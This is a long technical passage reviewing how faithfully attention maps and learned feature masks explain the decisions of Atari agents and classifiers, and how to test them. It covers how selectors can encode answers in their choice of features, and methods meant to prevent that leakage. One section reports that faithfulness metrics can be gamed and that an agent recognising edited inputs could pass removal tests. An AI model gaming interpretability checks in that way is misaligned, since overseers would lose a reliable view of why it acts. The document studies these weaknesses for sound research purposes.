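The check starts with a list of everything that enters the controller. In the agent of Mott and colleagues, that is the four answers, the four queries, the previous action, the previous reward and the controller's own memory. Only the answers come through the current map, and the queries add nothing beyond the memory. The reward gives the controller a little information that bypasses the map. Mott and colleagues limit it to between −1 and 1, but it can still indicate that a shot has just hit. In Breakout, a point means that the ball has just struck a brick and will soon come down, so an agent could time its paddle partly by the reward, even if the map has no bright area near the ball.

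Two substitutions test how much the agent's action depends on its memory. The first replaces the four answers with their averages over a long recording and leaves the memory alone. If the action probabilities barely change, the current map had little influence on the decision. The second keeps the answers and swaps in the memory from another moment of the game. A large change means the action depends on earlier frames. Mott and colleagues report neither test.

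The list should also cover the outputs. In this agent, the policy and the value estimate separate only in the last layers, so all four maps feed both. During play, the value estimate has no effect on the action. The tester can replace one head's answer at a time and record the changes in action probabilities and value separately. A head that changes only the value estimate does not belong in an explanation of the action. The size of the attention weights doesn't show which heads affect the action. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a 2026 paper on language models, describes earlier experiments in which removing the heads with the highest attention weights often did not have the largest effect.

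*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) gives a clear example, from speech, of a path around attention. It examines a detector of fake voices in which six groups of acoustic features attend over 13 layers of a pretrained speech network. The classifier receives both the attended summary and a plain average of the 13 layers, which bypasses the attention. Setting the attended summary to zero raised the detector's error rate by 0.76 percentage points for replayed recordings but lowered it by 0.67 points for synthetic speech. For synthetic speech, the map therefore described a part of the detector that increased its error rate.

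Won also removed one layer at a time from the attention and compared the resulting damage with the layer's weight. The correlation was 0.62 for replayed recordings and −0.28 for synthetic speech. With only 13 layers, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be distinguishable from chance, so the synthetic speech result shows no detectable relation, even though it is negative. The map was almost perfectly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.99 when Won resampled the data, so a map can apparently be stable and still uninformative. However, the result comes from a single trained network.

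Attention maps can also fail to reveal a change in a robot policy's internal state. *STAR* (2026) describes a method that steers a robot policy by altering its hidden state while it runs. The attention maps in three late layers looked much the same with and without the alteration, and so did the share of attention on the object the robot had to handle.

For networks with masked attention links, the path matrix of Horsch and colleagues does part of this tracking automatically, but any mixing by the convolutional layers before the attention has to be calculated separately.

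### Compute the receptive field

For the agent of Mott and colleagues, the calculation has three steps.

1. The convolutional layers have filters 8 and 4 pixels wide and strides of 4 and 2. One location therefore covers 1 + 7 + 3 × 4 = 20 pixels, and neighbouring locations are 4 × 2 = 8 pixels apart.
2. The convolutional LSTM has filters three cells wide, which adds one cell on each side: 20 + 2 × 8 = 36 pixels of the current frame.
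3. The LSTM also applies a filter three cells wide to its own previous state, so each earlier step adds another cell on each side. For the frame n steps back, the width is 36 + 16n pixels.

| Steps back | Width in pixels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 52 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 8 | 164 |

The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 pixels high. A location near the centre can draw on nearly the full width after about eight steps, or about half a second of play, and on the full height after about 11 steps. A location at the edge needs roughly twice as long as a central one to reach the opposite side.

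The paper's main text gives three convolutional layers, but its appendix gives two. The 27 by 20 grid fits two layers, because their combined stride of 8 divides the input's height of 210 into 26.25 rows, which the network rounds up to 27, and its width of 160 into 20 columns.

These widths are upper limits, and a trained network may use much less. To check, the tester changes a small patch of an earlier frame, far from a bright location, and records whether the content list at that location changes. The agent fails if, for example, an enemy on the right of the screen alters the content of a bright location on the left. That location may then be bright because of the enemy, in which case the map would highlight the wrong part of the screen.

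How a researcher draws the map can hide or show this uncertainty. Mott and colleagues lay the weights over the game frame at the resolution of the attention grid. Nikulin and colleagues draw each weight across the whole receptive field of its location, which covers all the pixels that could have contributed. With their standard design, this produces what they call very coarse maps, and the coarseness reflects how wide the receptive fields are. If the Mott agent's map were drawn the same way, with eight steps of memory included, a single bright location would light up most of the screen.

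### Remove the low weights and replay

The small weights in the dark areas of a soft attention map could together contribute a lot. Mott and colleagues tested this on trained agents. At every step, they set any weight below a fraction t of the map's largest weight to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1.

The weights in the earlier example were 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. With t = 0.1, the threshold is 0.081. Only the first two weights exceed it, and rescaling gives 0.88, 0.12, 0 and 0. The test can also detect a location that has a small weight but large content. When the first location held the number 1, the fourth held 20 and the others held zero, the weighted sum was about 1.62. After removal and rescaling, it is 0.88, and a controller that relied on the fourth location would act differently.

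Mott and colleagues ran this test on four games, 15 times with the low weights removed and 15 times with them left in. The table gives the score with the weights removed as a percentage of the original score. The last column gives a range of about two standard errors on either side of that percentage, if the ± figures are standard errors.

| Game | Score kept | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11 | 66–110% |
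| Ms Pacman | 89% ± 13 | 63–115% |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29 | 58–174% |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12 | 74–122% |

They conclude that performance does not degrade up to t = 0.1, but fifteen runs per setting are too few to show that. The runs rule out a collapse, since no range goes below half the original score, but they can't distinguish an agent that loses nothing from one that loses a quarter of its score in Breakout or Ms Pacman. If the true effect were the same in all four games, pooling the results would give about 93% ± 7, which still allows a loss of a fifth. Narrowing the Breakout figure to ± 3 points would take about 13 times as many runs, or 200 per setting, which is feasible in a simulator. More runs of the same agent still wouldn't show whether the result holds for agents trained from other random seeds.

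The test is also much stricter for some heads than for others, because the threshold is a tenth of the head's largest weight. Suppose one of the 540 locations has a weight of 0.5 and the others have about 0.0009 each. The threshold is 0.05, which removes half of the total attention. If the largest weight is 0.01 and the others are about 0.0018 each, the threshold is 0.001 and removes nothing. Mott and colleagues found both sharply peaked and diffuse heads in their agents. An unchanged score means little for a diffuse head, so a tester should report how much of the total weight the threshold removed.

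Removing low weights tests only whether the agent can do without the dark areas of the map, so testing whether it needs the bright areas means removing high weights. *CVTA* (2026) describes such a test for a network that forecasts irregular time series. The test removes the three most attended variables, rescales the remaining weights and measures the change in error, then does the same with the three least attended. Removing the most attended variables made the forecasts substantially and consistently worse. This is a paired comparison of the same forecasts with and without the removal, so differences between easy and hard cases cancel out. Someone testing an Atari agent can get the same benefit by comparing action probabilities on recorded frames rather than in live games, because two live games diverge after the first different action.

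A graded version of the test needs no threshold. *CAMAL* (2026), which trains attention using object outlines, removes pixels from most to least attended and tracks how far the model's confidence falls, then starts again and inserts them in the same order. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop steeply early in the removal and rise steeply early in the insertion. A slow, even decline means the ranking is little better than arbitrary.

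### Change what is bright, then what is dark

Changing the input image tests the whole agent, whereas deleting weights alters the network's internal sums. Mott and colleagues pasted a fish into the frames of Seaquest so that it came from the left at the start of an episode, which never happens in training. They changed only the pixels, so the fish did not exist in the game itself. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. The shot could not destroy the fish, so it stayed on the screen, and the agent turned back and fired again.

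The agent's reaction to the pasted-in fish is good evidence that it responds to what is on the screen and has not merely memorised the timing of the enemies. It is weaker evidence that the map shows what the agent used. The agent attended to the fish and fired at it, but the shot could have depended on information that reached the controller through another cell. A stricter test would paste in the fish and set the attention weights around it to zero. If the agent still turned and fired, attention to the fish was not the reason. The paper also shows only one such sequence, so we can't tell how often the reaction occurs.

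Other patterns in the maps can be tested in the same way. In Space Invaders, Mott and colleagues noticed two bright points that follow the player's ship, one on each side. They call these "trip wires" because the agent dodges when a bullet crosses one. In Ms Pacman, one attention head scans the corridors ahead, and the agent picks another path if there is a ghost. Both descriptions come from watching the agent play. If they are correct, the Space Invaders agent should dodge a bullet pasted onto a trip wire, but not one pasted off the wire at the same distance from the ship. The Ms Pacman agent should change its path for a ghost in a scanned corridor, but a ghost in an unattended corridor should have no effect until attention reaches it.

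Changing the regions that are dark on the map is the more important half of the test, because the case for a bottleneck depends on what it excludes. This is best done twice, by recolouring or scrambling a dark region first with the agent's original attention weights held fixed and then with the weights recomputed. If the action probabilities change while the weights are fixed, content from the region is leaking through wide receptive fields or through the many small weights. If they change only when the weights are recomputed, the dark region affected where the agent attended.

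The second result is common in principle, and a map can't show it. A selector that processes the whole image may leave a region dark because nothing is there, even though an enemy in that spot would have changed the map. Krauss and Yairi (2025) acknowledge this about their own masks in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*. Their network processes the full frames before it produces a mask, so locations that it sets to zero can still influence which ones it keeps. If a predictor trained on the masked image does well, this shows that the visible part is sufficient, but not that the rest of the image had no influence.

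A fair test would alter each bright region of the map and a dark one of the same size at a similar distance from the player's character, then compare the effects. Bright areas on an Atari map tend to lie near the character, where almost any change matters, so comparing them with a corner of the screen favours the map. *VAttnPO* (2026), a training method for models that process images and text, handles the equivalent problem by matching tokens for their average position. High-ranked and low-ranked tokens still differed in how much their removal affected the model. The paper concludes that attention is not arbitrary, but that it is neither a causal explanation nor a certificate of correctness.

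A crude edit can also change the action because the edited image is unlike those the network was trained on. *ActGaze* (2026) blurs one patch at a time in the input of a trained robot policy and measures how much the predicted movement changes. It uses only the relative sizes of these changes, because part of each change comes from the blurred image being unfamiliar. Pasting in objects from the game itself, as with the fish, reduces this problem further.

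### Compare the map with perturbation saliency

Perturbation saliency, a post-hoc method that blurs one spot at a time, gives a second estimate of what the agent used. Mott and colleagues let an agent play for more than 200 frames, then fed it the last frame repeatedly, blurring a different spot each time. They made one saliency map for the policy and another for the value estimate.

In the Ms Pacman example, the policy depended mainly on the area directly around the player, which matched one of the attention heads. The value estimate depended on the corridors further ahead, which matched the head that sweeps along possible paths. An unrestricted agent had similar but blurrier saliency for its policy, while its value estimate depended mostly on the score display. The comparison confirmed the attention map and also showed which head was relevant to the action and which to the value estimate,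 a distinction the map alone could not show.

The evidence is a picture of a single situation, though, and the paper doesn't measure agreement over many frames. Both methods also miss information already in the agent's memory. Mott and colleagues blurred only the last frame, which left that information intact, and the current attention map doesn't show it either. The two methods can therefore agree perfectly even when the action depends on something that happened a second earlier. Blurring the same place in each of the last ten or twenty frames would reveal that dependence.

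A spot that is salient but dark on the attention map suggests a leak, unless it lies within about 18 pixels of a bright location, where the receptive field can explain the mismatch. A spot that is bright but not salient may hold content that the controller ignores, or it may be one of two redundant cues. For example, if the agent can tell that it is in danger from either of two ghosts, blurring only one changes nothing. Blurring both together distinguishes redundant cues from ignored content.

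### Why a match with human gaze proves little

Several groups have compared attention maps with where people look. The human data come from *Atari-HEAD* (2019), which recorded the eye movements and actions of people playing 20 Atari games. Nikulin and colleagues tested five attention designs on five of the games. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales each map to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then averages its values at the pixels people looked at. A score of 0 is chance level, and a score of 1 means the values at those pixels averaged one standard deviation above the map's mean.

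| Design | Breakout | Enduro | Ms Pacman | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 soft attention, without its memory | 1.34 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 1.90 |
| Region-sensitive module (2018) | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.78 |
| Mask, locations separate | 0.51 | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.66 |
| Mask, sum-pooling | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 1.57 |
| Sharper mask, sum-pooling | 1.39 | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.80 | −0.23 |

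Each of four designs comes first in at least one game, and Nikulin and colleagues conclude that no model is a clear winner. They also say that all the models did better than random, but the sharper mask is below chance in two games. In one of them, Ms Pacman, the agent with the sharper mask played about as well as the standard network, even though its map pointed away from where people look.

Part of the agreement arises because people tend to look at the same areas of the screen most of the time, so a map that is always bright there can match them whatever is happening in the game. A second measure, shuffled AUC, corrects for this by testing how well a map separates where people looked in this frame from where they looked in other frames, with 0.5 as chance. In Enduro, the mask with separate locations has a clear lead on the first measure but scores 0.53 on this one. Krauss and Yairi found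 the same weakness in Enduro, where a plain blob in the middle of the screen matched predicted gaze better than their masks did (5.05 against 3.36), although they had trained the masks to predict human actions.

Even a genuine match with human gaze would show only that a map is plausible, because gaze data describe what people do and the agent may play differently. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human gaze with perturbation saliency from unrestricted agents. The correlation was already 0.17 before training, because an untrained network responds to conspicuous shapes. Training raised it to 0.32, and it rose in step with the score. Similarity to human gaze is therefore a useful hint about how well an agent has learned the game, but not about why it chose a given action. In Ms Pacman and Seaquest, the agents' saliency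 was closer to human gaze just before they lost a life than in ordinary play. In one frame, the agent was sensitive to an approaching ghost, as a person would be, but still ran into it.

A faithful map can score poorly when it is compared with human gaze. Guo and colleagues trained agents with different discount factors. In Breakout, an agent with a factor of 0.9 depended mainly on the ball, while one with a factor of 0.9999 depended mainly on the display of remaining lives. People rarely look at such displays because they can remember what they show. A map that correctly showed the second agent's reliance on the display would therefore score worse against human gaze than a misleading map that highlighted the ball.

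Gaze also doesn't capture everything people use, since they react to things at the edge of their vision or in memory. Krauss and Yairi kept 16% of each image and trained networks to predict the human player's action from it. Accuracy was about 4 percentage points lower when they chose the visible part by predicted gaze than when they used a mask trained for the purpose. One mask was all-or-nothing and the other was graded, so gaze may not account for the entire gap. Reinforcement learning agents that received only the part selected by predicted gaze played poorly in all six games.

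### The dispute over attention as explanation

The best-known argument about attention maps concerns text classifiers, but it also bears on agents. The classifiers that Jain and Wallace studied had a bottleneck too, because the last layer received only a weighted sum of the vectors for the individual words. Any problem with their maps could therefore also occur in a soft attention agent.

Jain and Wallace held that if attention explains a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. To test the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, which show how sensitive the prediction is to each word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 for recurrent networks, meaning that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared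 with 50% by chance. The correlation was about 0.65 for a simple network that processes each word separately before the attention.

For the second, they shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative review, the original map emphasised the word "waste". A map that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction, so the two maps can't both show which word was responsible.

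Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the first result but disputed the second. They argued that a trained part of the network computes the weights, so weights that an experimenter inserts by hand, separately for each review, do not describe anything the network would do. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first false, especially when the output is a single number that many combinations of 179 words could produce. A fair test requires finding a complete network that makes the same predictions with different maps.

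Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial networks, rewarding them for matching the original network's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's. This partly worked. On film reviews, one adversarial network kept its predictions within about 0.014 of the original's, while its maps differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount on average. But the new maps were usually less useful. The researchers tested them by giving fixed attention weights to a simple classifier that processes each word alone. Its F1 score (a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 0.905 with the original network's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with an adversarial network's weights. On one of the four datasets, which concerned anaemia, the adversarial weights did as well as the originals. The original weights thus contain information about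 which words matter, although a network could have reached nearly the same predictions with different weights.

How much of this applies to a true bottleneck in an agent depends on the argument.

**Mixing before the attention** can be as much a problem in agents as in text models. Jain and Wallace suspected that their maps failed because the recurrent layer had already spread each word's content across the whole text. The convolutional LSTM in Mott and colleagues' agent likewise spreads the content of each part of the screen across the whole screen within a second. AttentionAgent, which passes on only the positions of its patches, does not have this problem.

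The problem of **alternative weights** also applies to agents, but less strongly. In the Mott agent, each map has 540 weights, and the answer it produces has 184 numbers. Keeping the answer the same and making the weights add up to 1 imposes at most 185 conditions, which leaves at least 355 independent ways to adjust the map without changing the answer. Most of these adjustments may be tiny, because no weight can go below zero and few locations hold the same content as the ball. Still, the exact pattern of a diffuse map deserves little trust. It is also harder to change the weights without changing behavior in an agent than in a classifier with one output, because the answer enters the agent's memory and affects later actions too.

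**The test with equal weights** can be run on an image agent by replacing attention with average pooling. Wiegreffe and Pinter retrained their networks with all attention weights equal and found almost no loss on two news datasets, where F1 fell from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both datasets because attention that a network does not need can't explain its output. The recent Atari agents that did well with average pooling suggest that some attention maps would fail this test. Unlike the five checks above, it requires a second training run.

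**Variation between training runs** is also a concern for reinforcement learning agents. Wiegreffe and Pinter found that changing the random seed produced very different maps on one medical dataset, which makes finding an alternative map there less surprising. For unrestricted Atari agents, Guo and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.92 between the saliency maps of agents trained from different seeds. Built-in maps may not be as stable, so their stability has to be checked separately. Even then, stability would not make them faithful, as Won's detector showed.

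The dispute casts less doubt on the claim that dark areas had no influence than on the claim that bright areas were responsible. If a location's weight is zero, its content adds nothing to the sum, even if many other maps could have produced the same action. Jain and Wallace exempted hard attention from their criticism because, they argued, the selected inputs are responsible for the output by construction. Both points assume that each location's content describes only that part of the observation, and that the choice of locations does not itself convey information to the policy.

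A built-in attention map has no particular advantage for ranking the bright areas by importance. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone who wants faithful importance scores for each input would use attention, when saliency methods are designed to provide them. An auditor can use the bottleneck to rule out parts of the screen, then use a perturbation-based saliency method to find out which of the remaining parts changed the action.

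## How training can make the mask carry the decision

When a selector and a controller train together, they share one training signal, which rewards better results however the two parts achieve them. This allows encoding, in which the selector's choice of what to show reveals the answer. Jethani and colleagues proved that common training objectives for classifiers favour encoding, and much of their reasoning also applies to agents.

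### One pixel for ten digits

Jethani and colleagues studied systems in which a selector hides part of an input x and a predictor names the class y from the rest. The predictor corresponds to an agent's controller. The two train together to maximise the average of

log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s).

Here s is the selection, with a 1 for each feature the selector shows and a 0 for each it hides, and m(x, s) is the input with every hidden feature blanked out. The predictor assigns probability q to the correct class. The penalty R grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets its weight. The objective does not depend on why a selection helps the predictor.

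Their first lemma covers tasks in which the input fully determines the class and there are no more classes than features. In these tasks, the optimal selector shows at most one feature for each input. With D features, there are D + 1 ways to show at most one, including showing none. The selector can use a different one of these for each class, and the predictor can learn which class each represents and so predict every class correctly. Showing more features would raise the penalty without improving the predictions.

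An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and belongs to one of ten classes. A mask that selects at most one pixel can therefore take 785 forms, and only ten are needed to encode the class. Jethani and colleagues demonstrated this with L2X, an earlier method that fixes the number of selected features in advance instead of penalising it. L2X classified 96.0% of the digits correctly from a single pixel per image, compared with 97.8% for a model that received whole images. The pixel's location identified the digit, and its brightness hardly mattered.

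A further lemma extends the argument to uncertain answers. Each selection of pixels can then stand for a set of probabilities, such as "70% a four, 30% a nine". Even showing at most two of 784 pixels gives 307,721 possible selections.

These lemmas describe the best possible solution, which training may not find. INVASE, another jointly trained method, selected much the same pixels for every digit. Jethani and colleagues attributed this to poor optimisation.

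### Inputs that only steer a branch

Encoding can also affect just one part of an explanation. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. An abnormal level of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, means that the heart scan is informative, while a normal level means that a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector trained jointly with the predictor can show it the scan for patients with abnormal troponin and the X-ray for the others, without ever showing it the troponin level. The predictor doesn't need the level because the type of image reveals whether it was abnormal. Their second lemma proves that a penalty on the number of features makes this omission the preferred solution whenever each case uses a different set of features.

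One test used artificial data with eleven random numbers, where the sign of the eleventh determines which of the others affect the answer. The eleventh number therefore matters every time, but three jointly trained methods showed it in only 24% to 62% of cases.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves a more general version. The proof starts with a selector that always shows the switch, the feature that determines the branch. It then changes the selector to hide the switch whenever its value lies in one range, and lets the predictor treat a blank as a sign of that range. The predictions stay the same with one feature fewer, so the objective improves. If the switch has two equally likely ranges, the selector can hide it half the time without changing the predictions. In the paper's experiments, INVASE showed the switch in about 51% of cases and L2X in about 58%, close to what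 the proof predicts.

The same could happen in a game where the player has to fetch a key and then open a door, and a small display shows whether the player has the key. A selector could show the controller only the key before the player picks it up and only the door afterwards. The controller could then act correctly without seeing the display, which would be dark on the map in every frame. Someone reading the map would conclude that the agent ignores the display, although changing it would send the agent the other way. This kind of encoding is probably harder to notice than a single odd pixel, because the bright areas, the key and the door, are both relevant to the task.

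Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, found the same pattern in a language model's explanations. Llama 3 was given short film reviews, such as one saying that the day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. A second sentence either ended the review or told the reader to swap the two adjectives. The model had to judge the review's opinion of the film and list every word it had relied on. In over 70% of cases, it listed the adjective that described the film but left out the second sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

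The definition of encoding covers both the single pixel and the missing switch cases. A selection encodes if knowing that the selector chose it helps predict the answer beyond what the values it shows already reveal. A selector that always shows the same places can't encode, because its choice adds no information.

### How much a choice of patches can carry

AttentionAgent, the agent of Tang and colleagues that acts on the positions of ten patches out of 529, offers plenty of room for a code. The controller receives the positions in order of votes, so the number of possible messages is

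529 × 528 × … × 520 ≈ 2⁹⁰,

which amounts to about 90 bits. If the order carried no meaning, each set of ten patches would count once instead of 10! = 3,628,800 times. That removes about 22 bits and leaves about 69. In DoomTakeCover the agent has three possible moves, and naming one of them takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A single patch carries log₂ 529, about 9 bits, so even one patch is more than enough. In CarRacing the agent sets steering, acceleration and braking on continuous scales. Divided among these, 90 bits would allow about a billion settings for each.

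Showing only 5% of the pixels therefore makes the map easier to read, but it does almost nothing to stop the selector from encoding the decision in the mask, which only the selector's own limits can prevent.

AttentionAgent's selector has only 1,184 parameters. It receives no positions, so it can't distinguish a fireball on the left from an identical one on the right, and the controller has to use the coordinates to determine which way to dodge. The selector can signal which kinds of objects are present, such as a red lamp. It might also learn something about position from appearance, for example if the wall looks different near a corner.

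This selector therefore can't use most of the 90 bits, but a more powerful selector could use more of them. A deep convolutional network that processes the whole frame can compute the right move and encode it in the location it selects. In the masking agent MaDi, each mask value depends on only 7 by 7 pixels, which are too few to determine the best action in most scenes. A builder who wants to prevent such encoding should therefore keep the selector small and local, and let the controller combine the information.

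### An agent that attends only to noise

Tang and colleagues also trained AttentionAgent from scratch on a version of CarRacing with random noise in place of the grass. An agent trained on the normal track scored −58 there. The newly trained agents learned to drive, although all their patches lay on the noise and none on the road:

| Patches | Score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
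| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

These scores are well below the 914 that the normal agent gets on the normal track, but an agent that stands still scores about −100. Tang and colleagues call the behaviour a noise-avoiding policy.

The agent probably locates the road by elimination. The selector has no information about a patch's position, and the patches of noise look much alike, so its choices are roughly a random sample of the area beside the road. The positions of ten such patches show the controller where the road is not, and twenty outline the road better, which would explain why scores rise with the number of patches. Since Tang and colleagues report only one score for each number of patches, chance differences between training runs may account for part of the rise.

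If this explanation is right, the map correctly shows which patches passed the bottleneck, and the agent isn't using a secret code. The map still misleads, because a reader would conclude that the agent ignores the road and reacts to meaningless specks, when its steering depends on the road's shape throughout. Removing the bright patches wouldn't reveal this mistake, because the agent does need them.

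### Reward, sparsity and appearance

Three kinds of optimisation pressure can act on a map, and the evidence for each is different.

Reward alone doesn't favour a faithful map over one that encodes the decision, or the reverse, if both lead to the same score. Encoding arises when it is easier to learn or when the design leaves no other way to pass information on. The noise experiment is direct evidence from reinforcement learning that reward alone can produce a misleading map, because nothing in that agent's training penalised the number of patches or rewarded a particular appearance of the map.

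Adding a sparsity penalty makes the training objective favour masks that encode the decision over masks that select the features informing it, because encoding takes fewer features. Both lemmas about omitted or minimal features rely on this penalty, and the experiments that support them used classifiers. In one experiment, a jointly trained selector called BASE-X encoded the digits 1 and 7 by showing few or no pixels.

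People can add to this pressure without changing the objective. For the digits, Jethani and colleagues trained each method with several limits or penalties and kept the version that showed the fewest pixels while staying within 5% of the full model's accuracy. This is a sensible way to get readable maps, but it also selects for the most efficient code. A builder does the same by trying several penalties on an agent and keeping the sparsest map that still scores well. The sparse-link agent of Horsch and colleagues has a related penalty, but its target is a fixed fraction of open paths, which removes the incentive to go below it.

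**A loss that rewards maps for looking right** might include a bonus for resembling human gaze or for a reviewer's approval. The bonus depends only on the map, so the agent earns it whether or not the controller uses the highlighted areas. If the agent needs the score display but people never look there, the bonus favours solutions that keep the display dark on the map and pass its information through another route, such as a wide receptive field or an earlier frame. Agreement with gaze is then no longer evidence about the agent, because training has produced it directly. Choosing the agent with the most convincing maps from twenty training runs has a milder version of the same effect.

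This evidence also comes from models that classify text. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) showed that training can reduce a model's attention to words it still uses. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) cites that result and shows that numerical measures of faithfulness can also be manipulated. On film reviews, Hsia and colleagues raised one such score for attention maps from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing any prediction or explanation on the original reviews. They did this by detecting when the test had removed words from a review and answering differently in those cases. An agent that could recognise an edited frame could pass a removal test in the same way.

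Hints about where to look can still be useful early in training. The robot policy of Wang and colleagues had such a hint, but the hint soon faded out, and after that the map no longer had to match it.

### An evaluator trained on random masks

To detect encoding, Jethani and colleagues train a separate network, EVAL-X, to predict the class from inputs in which each feature is hidden with probability one half, regardless of the input's content. These masks contain no information about the class, so EVAL-X has to rely on the visible values. The tester then gives it inputs masked by the selector. If EVAL-X does much worse than the selector's own predictor, that predictor was probably inferring the class partly from which features were selected.

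| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Given the single pixel, the evaluator does about as well as guessing among ten digits. On chest X-rays with two possible diagnoses, L2X fell from 75.0% to 54.0% and BASE-X from 74.3% to 51.7%, so the parts of the image they showed were almost useless on their own.

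Retraining a new predictor on the selector's masked images would not reveal the problem, because the new predictor would learn the code too. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) uses this effect and reports that models retrained on inputs masked by post-hoc attribution methods were more accurate than the remaining values could explain, so these masks also carried information. Encoding can therefore occur even when the selector is not trained together with a predictor.

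REAL-X uses the evaluator's method in training. Its predictor learns only from random masks, so the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. On the artificial data, REAL-X's selections included the switch every time. On 50 X-rays, two radiologists almost always ranked its selections first, with an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best method. Human judgement agreed with the evaluator here, although nobody had trained the selectors to match radiologists' preferences.

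An example from Puli and colleagues, with three fair coins a, b and c, shows where the evaluator fails. If c is heads, the answer matches a in 90% of cases, and if c is tails, it matches b in 90%. An encoding selector shows only a when c is heads and only b when c is tails, so c is always hidden. When a is shown, the evaluator doesn't account for the reason it was selected, so it gives a match a probability of only 70%, the average of 90% and 50%. The log score below is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct answer, and values closer to zero are better.

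| Coins shown | Accuracy | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| c and the coin that matters | 90% | −0.33 |
| The coin that matters, c hidden | 90% | −0.44 |
| Always a | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always c | 50% | −0.69 |

The log score can separate the honest selection in the first row from the encoding one in the second, which accuracy can't do. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible log score never encodes. But if the selector may show only one coin, the honest selection is unavailable and the encoding one scores highest. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one input, it encoded. It left out the switch and showed the feature that mattered for at least 80% of inputs in a simulation, and for every image in a task with cats and dogs. Hsia and colleagues likewise found that simple encoding methods could reach top EVAL-X scores on text.

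Puli and colleagues propose a stricter score, STRIPE-X, which subtracts a penalty from the log score for how much the choice of what to show reveals about the answer beyond what the values shown reveal. In the cats and dogs task, an encoding selector that hid the switch had a log score of −0.41, better than the −0.61 of a non-encoding selector that always showed the same patch. With the penalty, the encoding selector fell to −0.87 while the other stayed at −0.61. The method needs a further network to estimate how predictable the choice is, and errors in either network can lower the score of a non-encoding selector or raise the score of an encoding one.

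### Selection that cannot leak

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning Predictions* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) derives the exact condition under which a selection reveals nothing beyond the values it shows. The probability of each selection may depend only on those values. If changing a hidden pixel changes the probability of making the same selection, the selector leaks. AttentionAgent fails this test, as does practically any agent that ranks patches, because a new fireball outside the ten chosen patches could push one of them out. The leak may be tiny, revealing only that no other patch received more votes.

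SUWR, the method of Oosterhuis and colleagues, meets the condition by revealing the input step by step. It starts with everything hidden and picks the first feature without information about the particular input. Each later choice, including the decision to stop, depends only on the features already revealed, which it can't hide again. In a test with ten binary features, Oosterhuis and colleagues computed the smallest error possible without leakage for each number of features shown. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all had errors below this limit, so they leaked. SUWR's error did not fall below it. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR was also more accurate than REAL-X, and it recognised one pair of trousers from two patches of 3 by 3 pixels.

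Ellinson and colleagues nevertheless list REAL-X among the methods that avoid leakage. They tested whether it showed the switch when it could choose any number of features, and it always did. Oosterhuis and colleagues count any dependence on hidden values as a leak, and Puli and colleagues allowed only one input. REAL-X therefore reduces encoding but doesn't rule it out, especially when it can choose only a few features.

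SUWR has two drawbacks. Its selector must make the first choice blind, and every step needs an extra run of the selector. The blind start may hurt an agent less than a classifier, because an agent can use its memory of earlier frames to choose where to look first. The 2014 glimpse network of Mnih and colleagues chose each new location from its memory of earlier glimpses. If an agent used memory this way, the guarantee would cover everything it had looked at since the start of the episode, rather than the current frame alone. The guarantee would also require that the selector receive no low-resolution view of the whole screen, unless the map marks that view as shown.

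The method of Ellinson and colleagues removes the blanks instead. Hide&Seek fills hidden features with random values drawn from the data, so the predictor can't easily tell which features are real:

z = m·x + (1 − m)·x̂,

where x is the real value, x̂ the random one and m a mask value between 0 and 1. Across 20 runs on each of three artificial tasks, the median rate at which it showed the switch was 100%. It took about 5 seconds per run, compared with 76 seconds for REAL-X and 79 minutes for INVASE.

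They state that leakage is impossible if the mask is strictly 0 or 1 and the random values are drawn to fit the features shown. However, their argument assumes that the set of shown features is fixed, whereas a real selector chooses it based on the input. Suppose a selector shows a coin when it is heads and hides it when it is tails. If the hidden coin is replaced with a blank, the predictor is right every time. If it is replaced with a random value, the predictor is right 75% of the time. The leak is much smaller but remains, because the predictor receives tails as input only when the coin was hidden, which means it was tails. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for another way of drawing the replacements.

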